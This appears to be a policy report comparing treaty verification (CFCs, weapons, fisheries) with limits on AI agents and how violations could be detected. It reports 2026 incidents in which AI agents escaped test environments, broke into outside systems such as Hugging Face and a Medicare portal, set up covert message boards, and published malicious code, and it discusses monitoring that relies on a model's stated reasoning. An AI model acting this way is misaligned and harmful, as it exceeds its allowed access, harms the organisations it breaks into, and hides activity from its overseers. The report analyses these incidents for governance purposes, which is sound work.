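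Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe have since asked which technologies make this problem worst. They compared 24 military technologies on two features. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see.

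| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: the fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Their results depend on the accuracy of their classification, and they accept that politics matters too. Chemical weapons are hard to classify because a filled shell is obviously a weapon, but its ingredients are widely used for other purposes. This suggests that inspections would expose too much. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes them anyway, perhaps partly because a visit to a paint factory threatens mainly commercial secrets, which inspectors can learn to protect. Biological weapons also have ingredients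 with civilian uses, and the treaty that bans them has no routine inspections.

### Scores for the third condition

The test is whether outsiders can usually detect a sizeable breach and name the violator in time, without the violator's help.

| Case | Score | Reason | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Partly met | Scientists could measure the total in the air but not trace it to a country, and governments relied on one another's reports. | Stations in eastern Asia made it possible to locate much of the illegal CFC-11, though only after several years. |
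| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Partly met | Inspectors could verify the destruction of declared stocks, and use often left evidence. Hidden stocks could stay hidden. | The OPCW gained the power to name attackers in 2018. Nobody has used a challenge inspection. |
| Fish stocks | Not met | Few outsiders could see where boats fished, and almost none could see what they caught. | Satellites now reveal many of the boats, while cameras and observers cover a small part of the catch. |

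CFCs score low, even though scientists traced the illegal gas so well, because an extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would probably have been impossible to notice in the late 1980s. The world was then emitting about 350,000 tonnes a year, almost all of it legally, so the extra gas would have been less than 4% of that. Cheating became easier to detect as the treaty phased out legal production. For tankers, the discharge limits would score "not met" and the equipment rules "met", although both applied to the same ships.

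## Whether removing an agent's limits can be detected

A deployer can remove an agent's limits by editing a sentence in its instructions or changing a setting so that the agent no longer asks for approval. Neither change releases anything that scientists could measure, unlike an illegal foam factory, which releases CFC-11. Outsiders can learn of the change only from records, from what the agent does afterwards or from someone who knows about it.

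### What leaves a physical trace

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI to observe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a large training cluster as an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and networking. An outsider with satellite images, electricity data and chip makers' sales records has a good chance of finding one.

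Loosening the limits on an agent needs little or no new equipment.

| Change | Physical trace | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Thousands of chips, a large power supply, cooling | Chip sales, electricity use, data-centre logs |
| Retraining an existing model to weaken its safety training | Almost none, because a small job on a few chips can be enough | The computer that ran the job |
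| Giving the agent wider permissions | None | The deployer's settings and access logs |
| Changing its instructions or goal | None | The deployer's files, and the provider's logs if another company hosts the model |
| Letting it run for longer | None on a server that is busy anyway | Usage and billing records |

Bounded and unbounded agents run on the same hardware. A server with eight advanced chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. The electricity meter gives the same reading whether the server runs 24 one-hour jobs that a person checks or a single day-long job that nobody checks. Agents that wait for approval can leave chips idle, but a shared server fills that time with other customers' work.

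Counting chips measures computing capacity but doesn't show whether an agent's limits are still in place. Daley also notes that models can gain new capabilities without another training run, by reasoning for longer when they run. Longer reasoning may then matter as much as a larger training run, and it is much harder to observe from outside.

### Following one violation

Suppose a company uses a hosted agent, one whose model runs on a provider's computers, to compare suppliers' prices. A norm requires the agent to stop after an hour and to ask before logging in to another company's system. On Monday an employee removes both limits. By Thursday the agent has worked for three days and logged in to a supplier's database with a password it found online.

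The best evidence is in the deployer's own logs, which can show who changed the settings, when, and what the agent did next. But outsiders normally see these logs only if the company agrees or a court orders it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs. His office later complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released them (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did ask the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. The agents had started leaving one another unauthorised messages on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

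Logs also help only if somebody reads them. One OpenAI team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not know that the agents had built a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. A search can be quick once a company knows what it is looking for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Within two days of starting, staff had found the six runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

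The provider of a hosted model has the next best records. It knows which account is paying, what text goes in and out, and how long the agent runs, so it could notice that the price-comparison agent had run for three days. It may not know what the deployer's own software allowed the agent to do, or how carefully anyone checked the work. A cloud company that only rents out servers usually knows which customer used which chips and for how long, but not what the model wrote.

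Providers would also have to find the violations among a large amount of ordinary use. Suppose a provider hosts a million agent sessions a day and 100 of them break a rule. An automated monitor that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the provider needs about 210 people working eight hours a day.

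Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that OpenAI built for its own training and evaluation runs. The tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The tools rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect why it acts as it does. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce that risk. The monitoring is voluntary, and the one-hour limit starts only when the tools detect a problem, so a problem they miss could continue for longer.

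The supplier in the example might notice the login. Hugging Face noticed its intruder through software that looks for unusual activity, and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company didn't know which model had powered the agents, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. A website's records show what an agent did there, but not what instructions it had or whether its deployer had removed a limit. A tightly bounded agent with a badly written task could have done the same thing.

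Identifying the source of the attack took information from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI's investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that their own agents were the intruders. If OpenAI had wanted to hide its role, it could have not contacted Hugging Face.

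Finally, an employee could report that somebody removed a limit and explain why, which a log may not show. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect secret AI research. But this works better for large projects such as frontier training runs, which involve many people, than for a change to an agent's settings, which one person can make. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 3% if three people know.

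Most of this evidence disappears if the company runs an open-weight model on its own machines. No provider has a record of the text or how long the agent ran. The only logs are those the company chooses to keep, and few people may know what the agent is doing. The supplier can still notice the login, but an agent that only analyses the company's own data or trades through its normal account may never do anything that looks odd to an outsider.

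There are legitimate reasons to run a model privately. Hugging Face did so when it analysed the attack, partly because the hosted models it tried first refused to process the malicious code. Using an open-weight model on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hospitals and banks have similar reasons to keep their data on their own computers, so treating every private agent as a likely violator would mean suspecting many honest users.

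### How long it took to discover the incidents of 2026

Several AI companies found in 2026 that their agents had entered outside systems without permission. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes an OpenAI agent that got around the controls on an Australian government portal while researching public medical spending. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the breach while reviewing older activity and, about four weeks later, emailed a public inbox at the agency responsible for the portal.

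AI companies told CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, that their agents had read business records and personal data during research and evaluation. According to Aryan in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, none of the affected organisations had noticed.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When others learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
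| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents set up a message board | From 12 May | An OpenAI team saw part of it in late May; the wider investigation began on 19 July | Public on 5 August | OpenAI; Fortune |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, mid-August | The agency on 10 September; the public in late September | Bot Mutiny; Asianet Newsable |
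| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI its role on 21 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI |
| Several companies' agents read Indian organisations' records | Before mid-October | The AI companies, in internal reviews | CERT-In told the public on 15 October | Aryan |

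Hugging Face was the only outside victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion by itself. Its case also led to the discovery of others. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had been less conspicuous at Hugging Face, the earlier breaches might have gone unnoticed in the logs for much longer.

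The table omits some incidents whose timing is less clear. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May.

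Even a prompt announcement may be incomplete. OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face attack a day after linking the attack to its models. A week later it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. The Australian government's response also took time. Staff at the agency read OpenAI's email a day after it arrived, reported it to the national cyber agency four days later and didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

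These delays matter because an agent can do a lot before anyone responds. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the breach and the email. The price-comparison agent takes three days per job, so it could finish 28 jobs in that time. An illegal CFC factory must run for much longer to recover the cost of its equipment.

Some attacks take only minutes. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a criminal campaign, directed through AI, in which the attacker took control of an American high school's network seven minutes after getting in. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real computers. Even a provider that responded within an hour would be too late to prevent the harm from attacks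 like these.

### Accidents and deliberate concealment

All these AI companies kept their logs, searched them and told someone what they found. A company that deliberately broke a norm would have reason to avoid all three. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* observes that governments depend on AI companies to disclose such breaches voluntarily. The table includes only incidents that someone discovered, so we can't infer from its delays how long a concealed violation would last, or how many there are.

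Detection could also take less time than these delays suggest. Anthropic had told Claude that its test environment had no internet access. Neither the company nor its testing partner knew that a mistake had left the connection open, so they didn't expect break-ins and weren't looking for them. Inspectors who expected violations might find them sooner, at least if the company let them look.

The incidents do provide some direct evidence about whether removing limits can be detected. OpenAI and Anthropic had run these models with fewer safeguards than their public products have, to measure what the models could do. This was a routine part of testing and broke no norm. But Hugging Face couldn't tell from its records that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, even after studying the attack in detail.

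An outsider would also need to know which limits applied. OpenAI has described separate incidents in tests by outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given the models internet access so that they could look for tools as a real attacker would. A record showing that a model was online would therefore have been evidence of a breach in Anthropic's tests but not in the institute's.

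Outsiders catch some people who misuse agents deliberately. CERT-In's searches found criminals using agents against Indian companies for money. The security firm GreyNoise identified at least 440 compromised installations, at 395 organisations in 48 countries, in the campaign that reached the American school. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December the AI company Perplexity blocked an agent trying to obtain its cloud credentials, while related attacks succeeded at two other companies. These attackers had victims who could look for them, but a trading firm that stops reviewing its agent's orders may have no victim until something goes wrong.

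### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

The most detailed proposals of 2025 and 2026 focus on chips. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and place large groups of them in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities.

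This limit works far better for training than for agents. If each H100 averages 400 trillion operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But those 16 chips, which fill two servers, are plenty for running agents on open-weight models. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would first check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. This check would not separate bounded agents from unbounded ones, because both run on existing models.

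Scher and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their proposed agreement. Better algorithms could make a model trained below the threshold more dangerous, so the agreement also restricts some research, which is harder to verify than chip use. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips, because reliable monitoring devices inside the chips still have to be developed. The agreement could also expose sensitive information, and it lacks political support.

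Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global register of chips, checks on the people who buy them, and controls built into the hardware, such as a cap on the number of operations or a licence that the owner has to renew. They aim to prevent dangerous models from being trained, which they contrast with oversight after deployment. They accept that some of the hardware isn't ready and that any fixed threshold will become outdated as training gets more efficient. A government could use the register to find out who owns a server and where it is, but not whether the agents running on it are supervised, and the owner could switch from a supervised agent to an unsupervised one within a day.

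Records of chip use would reveal more, including some secrets. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint office would compare them with the chip registers. If the two didn't match, inspectors could request managed access, a visit under agreed restrictions. The records might show how quickly a country can bring computers into service, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even simple reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements.

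Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections and secrets to AI, and adds that better monitoring technology can make the problem worse. If better analysis lets inspectors infer more from the same data, the inspected country will want to share less. The other side is then less certain and demands more access. Daley proposes systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors collected. Researchers have tested ways to do this on six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work against a hostile government.

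Governments also have to agree on how much certainty is enough, which is not a technical question. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Governments would face a similar argument over the smallest hidden AI project that inspectors must be able to find.

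In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The START I treaty on nuclear missiles scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, and agreements among many countries tended to be weaker than those between two. The team concludes that reporting duties would be easier to apply to AI than deep access to models and data. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose. They measure how strict the rules look on paper, not how often the rules detect violations.

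Checking an agent's limits would require particularly deep access. A chip record can leave out what the model was doing, but an inspector has to read an agent's instructions to know whether its goal was limited, and may also have to read its work to know whether it followed them. For a law firm's agent, that work could include clients' confidential documents.

### Rules that somebody could check

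The tanker rules worked better when they required equipment that an inspector could find than when they limited discharges that nobody measured. Some limits on agents could also require things that an inspector can find.

| Rule | What an inspector would check | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Providers register each hosted agent, with its deployer, task and permissions | Whether the agents running match the register | Private agents; vague or false descriptions |
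| Providers stop each agent after a fixed time unless a person renews it | Usage records | Broad goals and permissions; harm done within the time |
| Test agents can reach only listed sites | Whether a connection to any other site fails | Harm at the listed sites; unknown flaws in the barrier |
| Providers keep logs and report breaches within a few days of finding them | Whether the logs are complete, and when staff first knew | Breaches that nobody finds |

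A register of agents would make violators easier to identify. If every hosted agent carried an identifier, a company like Hugging Face could report a violating agent's identifier to the provider, which could look up the deployer. An agent without an identifier would stand out only if most honest agents carried one, much as illegal CFCs became easier to notice once legal production had nearly ended. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal to register chips and check customers could be a starting point, but the register would also need to cover agents.

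A cap on running time is the easiest of these rules to check because the provider can measure running time without reading anyone's documents, and there would be almost no false alarms. But the cap would have to shrink as models improve, since an agent using a model ten times as fast could do ten times as much work in the same hour. Regulators would also need to decide when several short sessions count as one long project. Even with a cap, an agent with a company's bank account and an instruction to increase profits could do a lot of damage in its first hour.

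Inspectors can confirm that a barrier exists more easily than they can confirm that it will hold. Eurasia Review recommends limiting agents' network access and giving them fake targets to attack. The limit on network access would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, since a simple test would have revealed the open connection. It might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an environment that was already supposed to block the internet.

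A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had told the Australian agency within three days of finding the Medicare breach, the delay would have fallen from 84 days to about 60. A deadline could also discourage a company from searching its logs, because it would run from the date the company found something. The rule would therefore have to require regular searches.

The checkable rules mostly cover time, access and records. None of them can establish whether an agent's goal is limited, because that is a matter of degree and requires judgment. A norm that relied only on these rules would allow some agents that most people would call unbounded.

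Software settings are also easier to change than a ship's tanks. A port inspector can reasonably assume that a tanker will still have its separate tanks next week, but inspecting an agent shows only its settings at that moment. The rules therefore work best when a provider enforces them continuously and an outside auditor checks the provider.

### Scores for the third condition

The scores show whether a violation would be observable under conditions in late 2026. Agents that developers run internally have their own row because the developer is also the deployer, so no separate provider can check its records.

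| Type of agent | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agents that customers run | Partly met | Providers can see running time and much of the work, and can name the account. Outsiders need the provider's cooperation, and some permissions are visible only to the deployer. |
| Developers' own agents | Partly met | Outsiders have learned of serious breaches, but often months late and mostly because the developer told them. METR's access at Anthropic improves this at one company, with its consent. |
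| Open-weight agents on private machines | Not met | Most violations would leave no record outside the deployer's control. Outsiders might notice an attack, but usually not the missing limit. |

If providers enforced a cap on running time and auditors had access to their usage records, the score for hosted agents could rise to "met" for that cap. But strict checks on hosted agents would give some deployers a reason to move to private machines, where nobody can check, although some of them would stay because open-weight models lag behind.

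## How well the three conditions predict success

Whether the three conditions predict success depends on what success means. It can mean that the parties obey the rules, that they behave differently because of the rules, or that the harm that prompted the rules decreases. An agreement can achieve one of these without the others.

### Compliance, behaviour and harm

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, had high compliance but did little to limit harm. All 36 countries that took full part met their targets for 2008 to 2012, nine of them by buying credits for cuts in other countries. But emissions in Russia and much of eastern Europe had collapsed along with their economies before anyone signed, so those countries could meet their targets without further effort. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels were over 40% higher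 in 2012 than in 1990.

A country that breaks a treaty can also change its behavior more than one that keeps it. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant and would continue at that level without a treaty. One promises to cut to 95 and does so, while the other promises to cut to 50 but reaches only 60. The second country has broken the treaty, but it has cut 40 units, eight times as much as the first.

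Voluntary rules may change nothing even if nobody defies them. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, researchers asked well-placed people in four rich countries about a 2010 code on hiring health workers from abroad. Both eleven months and four years after its adoption, most said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation.

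Behaviour can change long before the harm decreases. Industrial countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996, but the gases stay in the air for decades and the ozone layer is still recovering. Young (2011) notes in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* that scholars disagree substantially about how well such regimes solve the problems that led governments to create them.

### When compliance is high because little was asked

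Most governments keep most of their treaty promises, even though few treaties include penalties for breaking them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn against concluding that punishment is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who supported cuts to music funding. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, and finds about the same number in both. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

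An agreement's depth is how much it changes what the parties do. Downs and colleagues illustrate its importance with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods if they had no treaty. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A threat to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

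Arms control gives some support to this argument. The SALT II agreement of 1979 was easy to keep because it let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more restraint, and its members cheated. For example, it capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced.

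Downs and colleagues also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, arguing that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before its ratification. But world CFC production was still close to its record in 1988, the year before the treaty took effect, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. Their argument is more plausible if it applies only to the treaty's modest first target and not to the full ban that followed.

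### The correlation between depth and enforcement

If deep agreements need stronger threats, we would expect governments to attach stronger penalties to them. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a test of this on 50 environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, a fine or enforcement through national law. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

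The result is weaker than it looks. Thirty-five of the agreements had almost no enforcement, so the result probably depends heavily on the other 15. The sample also leaves out agreements that the United States never joined or that had lapsed. Nor does the result show that penalties make agreements more ambitious, because governments may add penalties to agreements that are already ambitious.

The measure of depth is another problem, and Downs himself calls it crude. The team compared behaviour after the agreement with behaviour at the time of signing, which assumes that nothing would have changed without the agreement. If pollution was already falling by 5% a year, it would be 40% lower after ten years, and this would count as a deep cut under the treaty even though the treaty did nothing to cause it. If pollution had been growing by 5% a year and the treaty froze it, the measure would show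 no change after ten years, although pollution would be 39% lower than it would have been without the treaty.

If a party would have switched to a cheap substitute anyway, the agreement will look successful but may have changed very little. The availability of a cheap substitute may therefore predict compliance much better than it predicts how much difference an agreement makes.

### Is non-compliance a matter of capacity?

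The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that most treaty violations aren't deliberate but happen because the wording is unclear, because governments lack money or trained officials, or because change takes longer than the treaty allows. Downs calls this the "managerial" view. Its remedy is to settle disputes, provide help and make everyone's conduct more transparent. Its supporters argue that punishment is expensive, tends to fall on weak countries and can sour relations. They also point out that treaty bodies hardly ever punish anyone.

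Downs replies that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so rare punishment is consistent with both views. He also doubts that vague wording and lack of capacity are always innocent. Negotiators may leave a rule vague because they couldn't agree on a clear one, and a government decides how much to spend on inspectors. If violators receive aid, others may see less reason to comply. According to Downs and colleagues, rich fishing nations that ignored catch limits could afford to monitor their boats but saw no point in restraining them while other countries' boats kept fishing.

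Russia's violation of the Montreal Protocol fits both views. The country missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production while its economy was in crisis. Other governments paid to close its factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000, but Russia had also faced the threat of trade restrictions. The money addressed a lack of capacity, though nobody can say whether it would have worked without the threat.

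Governments may also be able to avoid choosing between an ambitious treaty that members break and a modest one that they keep. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* describes research on how states adjust treaty details to make real progress on a problem. The Montreal Protocol, for example, included delayed deadlines and a fund for developing countries.

Another way is to start small. Downs compared 14 environmental agreements that began with nearly everyone and weak obligations with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical stricter agreement had achieved significantly more cooperation, even after allowing for size, while nearly a third of the broad ones seemed to have achieved nothing. The stricter agreements also grew in membership by an average of 308%. Seven agreements is a small sample, but the result suggests that a few committed parties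 can make a useful start even if they can't solve the whole problem alone.

### A review of 224 studies

The largest body of evidence on whether treaties work comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues of 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises the results. Treaties on trade and finance tended to achieve their aims, while those in other fields often fell short. Enforcement was the main feature negotiators could change to make other treaties more effective. Successful treaties seemed to work more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes.

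The last two findings can both be true, because a penalty can reinforce a norm by showing that others take it seriously. Governments may also accept penalties only where they already intend to comply, in which case enforcement is partly a sign of commitment. An average across 224 studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

Such a review may also miss some successes. Studies often compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that didn't, but every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so no outside group remained for comparison. If a treaty makes a new technology cheaper everywhere, countries outside the treaty adopt it too, and the comparison understates the treaty's effect. A published plan for a review of this kind, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, noted that results might vary with each study's method and the number of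 countries in the treaty.

Trade treaties fit the three conditions poorly. They involve many exporters, and a protected industry has no cheap substitute for its tariff. But a foreign exporter notices a new tariff immediately, and its government can retaliate against the country responsible. The United States threatened or imposed retaliation in half of the cases it took to the world trade body between 1974 and 1994, according to Downs and colleagues. Observable violations and targeted retaliation seem to have compensated for the absence of the other two conditions. Retaliation is harder to target under agreements that protect the air or the sea, because a country that responds to a breach by polluting more hurts everyone.

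### What arms control history adds

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examined attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They count an attempt as successful if states held back, with or without a treaty. They first ask whether states want the limit, which depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible it seems. They then ask whether the limit is feasible, which depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many states have to agree.

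Three of these criteria closely match the three conditions. A weapon has little military value if something else does the job as well, needing only a few states to cooperate resembles concentrated production, and states can check compliance only if violations are observable. CNAS adds that formal inspection isn't always necessary. The ban on expanding bullets had no inspections, and under the SALT agreements each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

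Two further conditions are worth adding: the rule should be clear, and armed forces should be able to obey it. Before the First World War, a submarine was supposed to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that this exposed the submarine to attack even from a lightly armed ship, and the rule collapsed. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain then bombed Berlin, and the restraint ended. In both cases everybody could see the violations, but armed forces could hardly avoid them.

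Both works also emphasise reciprocity. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always followed. This helps explain why observability has mixed effects. It discourages a first breach by making retaliation likely, but it can make restraint break down faster if a breach happens.

The three conditions came from studying the same history that they explain, so their fit with it isn't an independent test. A newer dataset can't provide one either, because it covers what agreements require and not whether states complied. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, April 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how they check compliance. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification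 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### Eight regimes compared

The table below scores eight cases using the tests for the three conditions. The scores are this report's own reading of conditions at the start of each obligation, or in the 2000s for leaded petrol, which had no worldwide treaty. The result depends on whether behaviour changed substantially in the intended direction.

| Regime | Affordable substitute | Concentrated producers who gain | Observable violation | Result |
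|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Met | Met, narrowly | Partly met | Success |
| Methyl bromide, 1997 | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Success, years late |
| Fur seals, 1911 | Partly met | Met | Met | Success until 1941 |
| Tanker oil (equipment rules), 1978 | Not met | Not met | Met | Success |
| Leaded petrol, 2000s | Met | Partly met | Met | Success, years late |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Mixed: declared stocks gone, some use continues |
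| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Failure for two decades |
| High-seas fish | Not met | Not met | Not met | Mostly failure |

Some of these scores need explaining. The countries that hunted fur seals at sea would not have stopped without a share of the skins, so their substitute depended on others providing that share. Hunting ships were easy to detect because they had to come near the herds and sell their skins in a few markets. A few companies made methyl bromide, and they had no replacement to sell. Illegal use was harder to detect because the sea also emits methyl bromide and legal use in quarantine could hide illegal use. Anyone with the right equipment can test petrol for lead.

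Tankers are the only success without cheap substitutes or concentrated producers, so neither condition is necessary. Tanker owners were numerous, and separate tanks cost them money. Having observable violations is the only condition that is at least partly met in all five successes and not met in either failure.

This conclusion could change if two cases were coded differently. Biological weapons count as a failure because the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme after promising not to. But no country is known to have used them on a large scale in war since 1972, so a reader who cares mainly about harm could call the ban a success. No condition would then be at least partly met in every success. For tankers, concentration might be "partly met" if the producers are the shipyards and certifying societies, of which there were far fewer than owners. Concentration would then be at least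 partly met in every success, but also in the biological weapons failure.

The result also depends on whether partly met conditions count. If they don't, no condition is present in every success, because outsiders could only partly observe violations of the CFC and methyl bromide rules.

The pattern could also be a coincidence. Excluding chemical weapons, whose result is mixed, each condition is "not met" in exactly two of the seven remaining cases. If those two cases were chosen at random, there would be a 1 in 21 chance that they were the two failures. With three independent conditions, the chance that at least one would match the failures is about 14%. The real risk of error is greater, because the cases are not a random sample and anyone scoring them already knows how they ended.

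### A secret biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the site, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. It took until the 1990s for an independent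 team to show that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. Many people had kept the secret for a long time, which suggests that a large workforce is less likely to produce a whistleblower than its size implies, at least where speaking out is dangerous and each worker knows only part of the project.

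The failure is also evidence against relying on substitutes. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still wanted biological weapons. The United States, which had similar alternatives, gave up its programme in 1969, before the treaty existed and without any guarantee that the Soviet Union would do the same. Some Soviet officials later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

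Observing a violation helps only if somebody responds. American officials knew or suspected that Japan was breaking parts of the Washington Naval Treaty, but Downs and colleagues report that domestic politics discouraged them from acting. Governments still haven't agreed on inspections for biological weapons, and Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked a proposal in 2001.

### Fish stocks that recovered

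Some fisheries succeed. The United States rebuilt about 50 fish stocks between 2000 and 2023, according to its own fisheries agency. Many boats fished most of these stocks, and their crews had no better substitute for their lost catch than crews elsewhere.

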